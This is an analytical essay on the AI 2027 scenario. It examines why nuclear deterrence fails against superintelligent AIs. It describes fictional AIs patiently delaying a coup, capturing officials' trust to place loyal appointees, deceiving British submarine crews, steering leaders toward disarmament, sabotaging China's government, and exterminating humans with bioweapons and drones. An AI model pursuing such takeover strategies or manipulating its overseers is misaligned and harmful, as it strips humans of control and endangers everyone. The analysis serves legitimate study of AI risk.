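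## Why do nuclear arsenals protect no one in 2030?

In the slowdown ending, the regime change that China's General Secretary feared in November 2027 happens around 2030. Pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The Party's leaders conclude that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them. The protests turn into a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, and elections follow. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads but fires none of them. According to AI 2027, the American and Chinese superintelligences had been planning the regime change for years. Similar events happen in other countries, which then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

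In the race ending, Consensus-1 has filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean with factories by early 2030, and it easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone within hours, using biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors, including "sailors on submarines". Some of those submarines presumably still carry nuclear missiles, since nobody in the story removes them.

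### An arsenal that did deter an AI

In December 2027 Agent-5 puts off a coup partly because humans still have access to nuclear weapons. This is the only time in either ending that an arsenal deters an AI. According to the footnote that mentions this case, deterrence works so well because Agent-5 wants the resources of distant space and would lose only a tiny fraction of them by starting to collect them a few years late.

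Suppose Agent-5 loses a billionth of what it wants for each year it delays a coup, and a coup now would have a 90 percent chance of success. If waiting two years raises that chance to 99 percent, Agent-5 gains nine percentage points and loses two billionths. It should keep waiting as long as another year improves its chances even slightly.

An opponent as patient as Agent-5 is easy to deter for a while. The arsenal doesn't have to be reliable, because even a one in a thousand chance that a President would bomb the datacenters is a good reason to wait. But Agent-5 uses the time to remove that danger. The humans don't know they are deterring it, so instead of keeping it away from the armed forces, the President lets it into them within months.

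The nuclear part of the threat may also matter less than it seems. In late 2027, people could stop Agent-5 by cutting power to a few large datacenters or bombing them with ordinary explosives. They would need nuclear weapons only if Agent-5 had already taken the sites and could defend them. The footnote lists humans' lead in physical capabilities first, and that lead probably accounts for most of the threat.

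### When it stops working

AI 2027 never explains when or why this protection ends. It calls the same December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. By late 2029, everyone knows that the AIs could completely overpower them.

New weapons might explain the change. Agent-5 could have built interceptors good enough to stop most human missiles, though decoys and the number of missiles make that uncertain. Sabotage would have been easier, because AIs run the factories that make the two militaries' new missiles and could have hidden a fault in each one. That wouldn't affect the older missiles, which were in service before Agent-5 existed.

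The growth of the robot economy is a better explanation. If it doubles every year and a nuclear attack destroys 90 percent of it, it needs

log₂(10) ≈ 3.3

doublings to recover, which takes 3.3 years. An attack that destroyed 99 percent would set it back by 6.6 years. That would be a catastrophe for a human government, but an AI that barely minds a few years' delay has little to fear from it. Nuclear weapons can deter such an AI only if they could stop it permanently, or for long enough that people could finish the job. In December 2027 they probably could, since Agent-5 still needed people to make its chips and repair its power plants. By late 2029 there are zones all over the world, full of robots that can build more robots. The deterrent could therefore expire without anyone destroying a single warhead.

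Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030 to attack, and most people take the delay as evidence that it is safe. It is using the time to gather more power and make success more certain, so some remaining human ability to resist may be holding it back.

### What retaliation needs

A country that threatens retaliation has to know who attacked it and be able to reach something the attacker values. Its chain of command has to work, and the people in it have to be willing to fire.

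| Requirement | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| A known attacker | Missing: nobody realizes there is an attack until it is too late | Uncertain: China's leaders blame their AI but may be unable to prove America's role |
| Something it values within reach | Mostly missing: its factories are everywhere | Present: American cities and datacenters |
| A working chain of command | Destroyed within hours | Doubtful: AIs are integrated into the military |
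| The will to fire | Perhaps left in a few submarine crews | Probably missing |

Consensus-1 has no homeland in the race ending. Its factories are in America, China and the countries that invited them, so a government that wanted to punish it would have to bomb its own territory. By 2029 these factories also fund the basic income that most people live on, so destroying them would hurt the survivors of a war more than it would hurt Consensus-1.

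In the slowdown ending, China could probably still hit American cities. But its leaders would have to order the strike, and accept the destruction of their own country in return, on the suspicion that Washington was behind a crowd of Chinese protesters. Early on, the protests might look too small to justify a strike. Later, officers might refuse to launch one for a government that was about to fall.

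The Soviet Union collapsed in roughly this way, despite having more than 25,000 nuclear warheads. In August 1991, officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his villa in Crimea and cut his communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The coup failed after three days, and by the end of the year the country no longer existed. Nobody tried to save it by threatening to use the warheads. Russia took over most of the arsenal, and by late 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent it the warheads left on their territory.

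This is good evidence that a state can fall while its missiles survive. But China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely, and in 2030 they would have much better grounds than Gorbachev's opponents for thinking that a foreign power had organized theirs. One furious leader might be enough. Suppose 20 Chinese missile brigades could fire nuclear weapons, and each had a 2 percent chance of obeying a last order from Beijing. The chance that at least one would fire is

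1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

Safer-4 works for Americans, so it would presumably want far better odds before starting a coup. It could have those odds if the AIs in China's military stopped the launch order from reaching any brigade.

### Who can order a launch

Nuclear forces are supposed to fire whenever the right person orders it and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because each safeguard against an unauthorized launch can also block an authorized one. If an order has to pass through five people and an AI has a 30 percent chance of stopping each of them, the order gets through only about 17 percent of the time.

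In the United States, the President alone can order a nuclear attack. He identifies himself with a code from a card he carries, and missile crews check the order against codes in their own safes. Published accounts suggest that since the late 1990s, submarine crews have also needed a code from outside the submarine to reach the key that fires their missiles. If so, a crew that lost contact with the government could not launch its dozens of warheads. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, but whether anyone has such permission today is secret.

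America's nuclear command system is probably the easiest for an AI adviser to neutralize, because the adviser has to influence only the President. In the race ending, senior officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. Most of the President's possible successors would be talking to it too.

In the slowdown ending, the President still controls the missiles, but the AIs obey the Oversight Committee over any single member. The committee includes five to ten technology executives and as many officials. If the members decided to keep power permanently, which an appendix to AI 2027 describes as plausible, a President who objected couldn't credibly threaten them with nuclear weapons because they and their datacenters are in his own country, and everyone else in America would have even less protection.

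In China, an AI that managed transport and messages could also delay the Central Military Commission's orders, or the fitting of stored warheads to missiles, without openly disobeying anyone. Nothing in the public record suggests that a Chinese submarine captain may fire on his own authority.

Russia has a system called Perimeter for launching its nuclear missiles if its leaders are lost. *The Dead Hand*, by the journalist David Hoffman, describes how the Soviet system was meant to work. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

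An AI adviser would have trouble reaching those officers, who are underground and might be using very old equipment, but it wouldn't need to. An epidemic or a coup could silence the leadership without causing any nuclear explosions, and the system would still be off if nobody had seen a crisis coming.

### The submarine with a letter

Britain is the hardest case. It keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, and each of its missile submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, known as a letter of last resort. The commander opens it only after deciding that the British government no longer exists. As far as is publicly known, the crew can fire without a code from ashore. The letter is on paper in a safe, so an AI can't hack it, nor can it talk to a crew that has been silent for weeks.

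Consensus-1 might be able to deceive a British submarine's crew. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one test for whether Britain has survived is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air, and Consensus-1 could easily keep it running. If Consensus-1 had the right codes, it could also send the submarine routine orders, and the crew might come home without suspecting anything.

Prime ministers have reportedly considered ordering commanders to retaliate, hold fire, join an ally, or decide for themselves. They probably wrote their orders with a nuclear attack by another country in mind. To retaliate against an AI, a commander would have to conclude that it had killed everyone, then select factories in Britain, America or China that his missiles might not be programmed to hit.

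He also wouldn't have enough warheads. In 2010 Britain limited each submarine to 40, though it no longer publishes the number. If the robot economy had 2,000 equally important sites, 40 warheads could destroy 2 percent of it. If the economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 11 days.

The last part of the race ending, in which drones kill the submarine crews, is easier to believe than the submarine attack proposed in 2028. Consensus-1 doesn't have to strike every submarine at once, because a surviving submarine can't do it much harm. If output had doubled every year since the end of 2028, and each drone again took as much capacity as a hundred robots, the factories would need only about three and a half months to build the 100,000 drones that could cover the American patrol areas. Consensus-1 could also wait for the crews to run out of food.

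### Rules against the opposite danger

Governments have mostly worried that an AI might launch nuclear weapons when no human wanted it to. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was the first of its kind between the two countries (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

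Five weeks later, Congress wrote a related principle into law. According to the text on the website CustomsMobile, the use of AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear decision. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for violations.

Congress has since considered a stricter rule. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill would still let AI help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. It would have the Pentagon study whether relying on AI erodes the skills troops need. By mid-November 2026 the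 full Senate had not taken up the bill. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), negotiators were working on a compromise with the House, and both chambers' bills will expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that, despite the understanding the two leaders reached in Shenzhen, their governments still have to decide which military operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the general principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

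Consensus-1 could obey every rule that keeps nuclear weapons under human control. It never needs to launch one and only needs people not to, and a system that requires a human decision won't fire once everyone is dead. To remain a threat to Consensus-1, a weapon would have to fire by itself after its owners died. Human control rules out such a weapon with good reason, since a broken radio could also set it off.

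### What years of trust could do

Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's bunkers seem safe from an AI that tries to break in. But in the race ending, AIs advise the American government for two and a half years before the attack, and they could change the nuclear system from inside.

An appendix to AI 2027 claims that the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems plausible only because most senior officials trust Agent-5, and no lobbyist has the trust of so many at once. By mid-2028, losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend together, and they almost always accept its recommendations.

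Military officers usually change jobs every two or three years, so by mid-2030 most people in the American chain of command would have got their posts while an AI was advising on appointments. Another appendix describes how a would-be dictator could put the most loyal person available in any post that formally needs a human, and that person would then follow an AI's instructions. Consensus-1 could do the same. A human would still approve every decision, but the approval would mean little. Sky News Arabia makes this point about the Shenzhen understanding, noting that an officer without time or independent information may simply agree with the machine.

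An adviser could also recommend getting rid of the weapons. After the 2029 deal, retiring expensive missiles and closing the radio stations that send orders to submarines would sound sensible. A British prime minister who took office in 2029 might well ask an AI what to write in the letters to submarine commanders, and a letter telling a commander to hold fire would help Consensus-1 as much as no letter at all.

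This reply is convincing for Washington, and for Beijing in both endings. It is weaker for the parts of an arsenal that AIs seldom touch, because Consensus-1 couldn't be sure it had won over every officer in the bunkers. That uncertainty doesn't matter in the race ending, since a few stray warheads can't stop Consensus-1 by then. But in the slowdown ending they could kill millions of Americans, so capture has to be nearly complete.

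### Russia disappears

AI 2027 stops following Russia and its arsenal in both endings. In the race ending, Russia last appears in October 2027, among the countries demanding a pause. In the slowdown ending, the story last names Russia in February 2028, when it hints at "strategic countermeasures." The story describes only America and China replacing their chips under the treaty.

Both endings depend on events in Moscow. In the race ending, Russia might accept an AI adviser with one of the economic zones that spread around the world in late 2029. The AI would then have less than a year to win the trust of Russian officers, compared with two and a half years in Washington. In the slowdown ending, Russia could be among the other countries where "similar events" occur. If China's government fell first, the Kremlin would have a warning that Beijing never had, and Russian leaders have for decades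 accused the United States of organizing revolutions. Since November 2024, Russia's nuclear doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons against conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty, and the Kremlin would decide whether a coup assisted by foreign drones qualified.

Being behind in AI may even protect Russia from this kind of capture. A Russian general who doesn't use an American or Chinese AI gets worse advice than his rivals, but he is much harder for Consensus-1 to influence.
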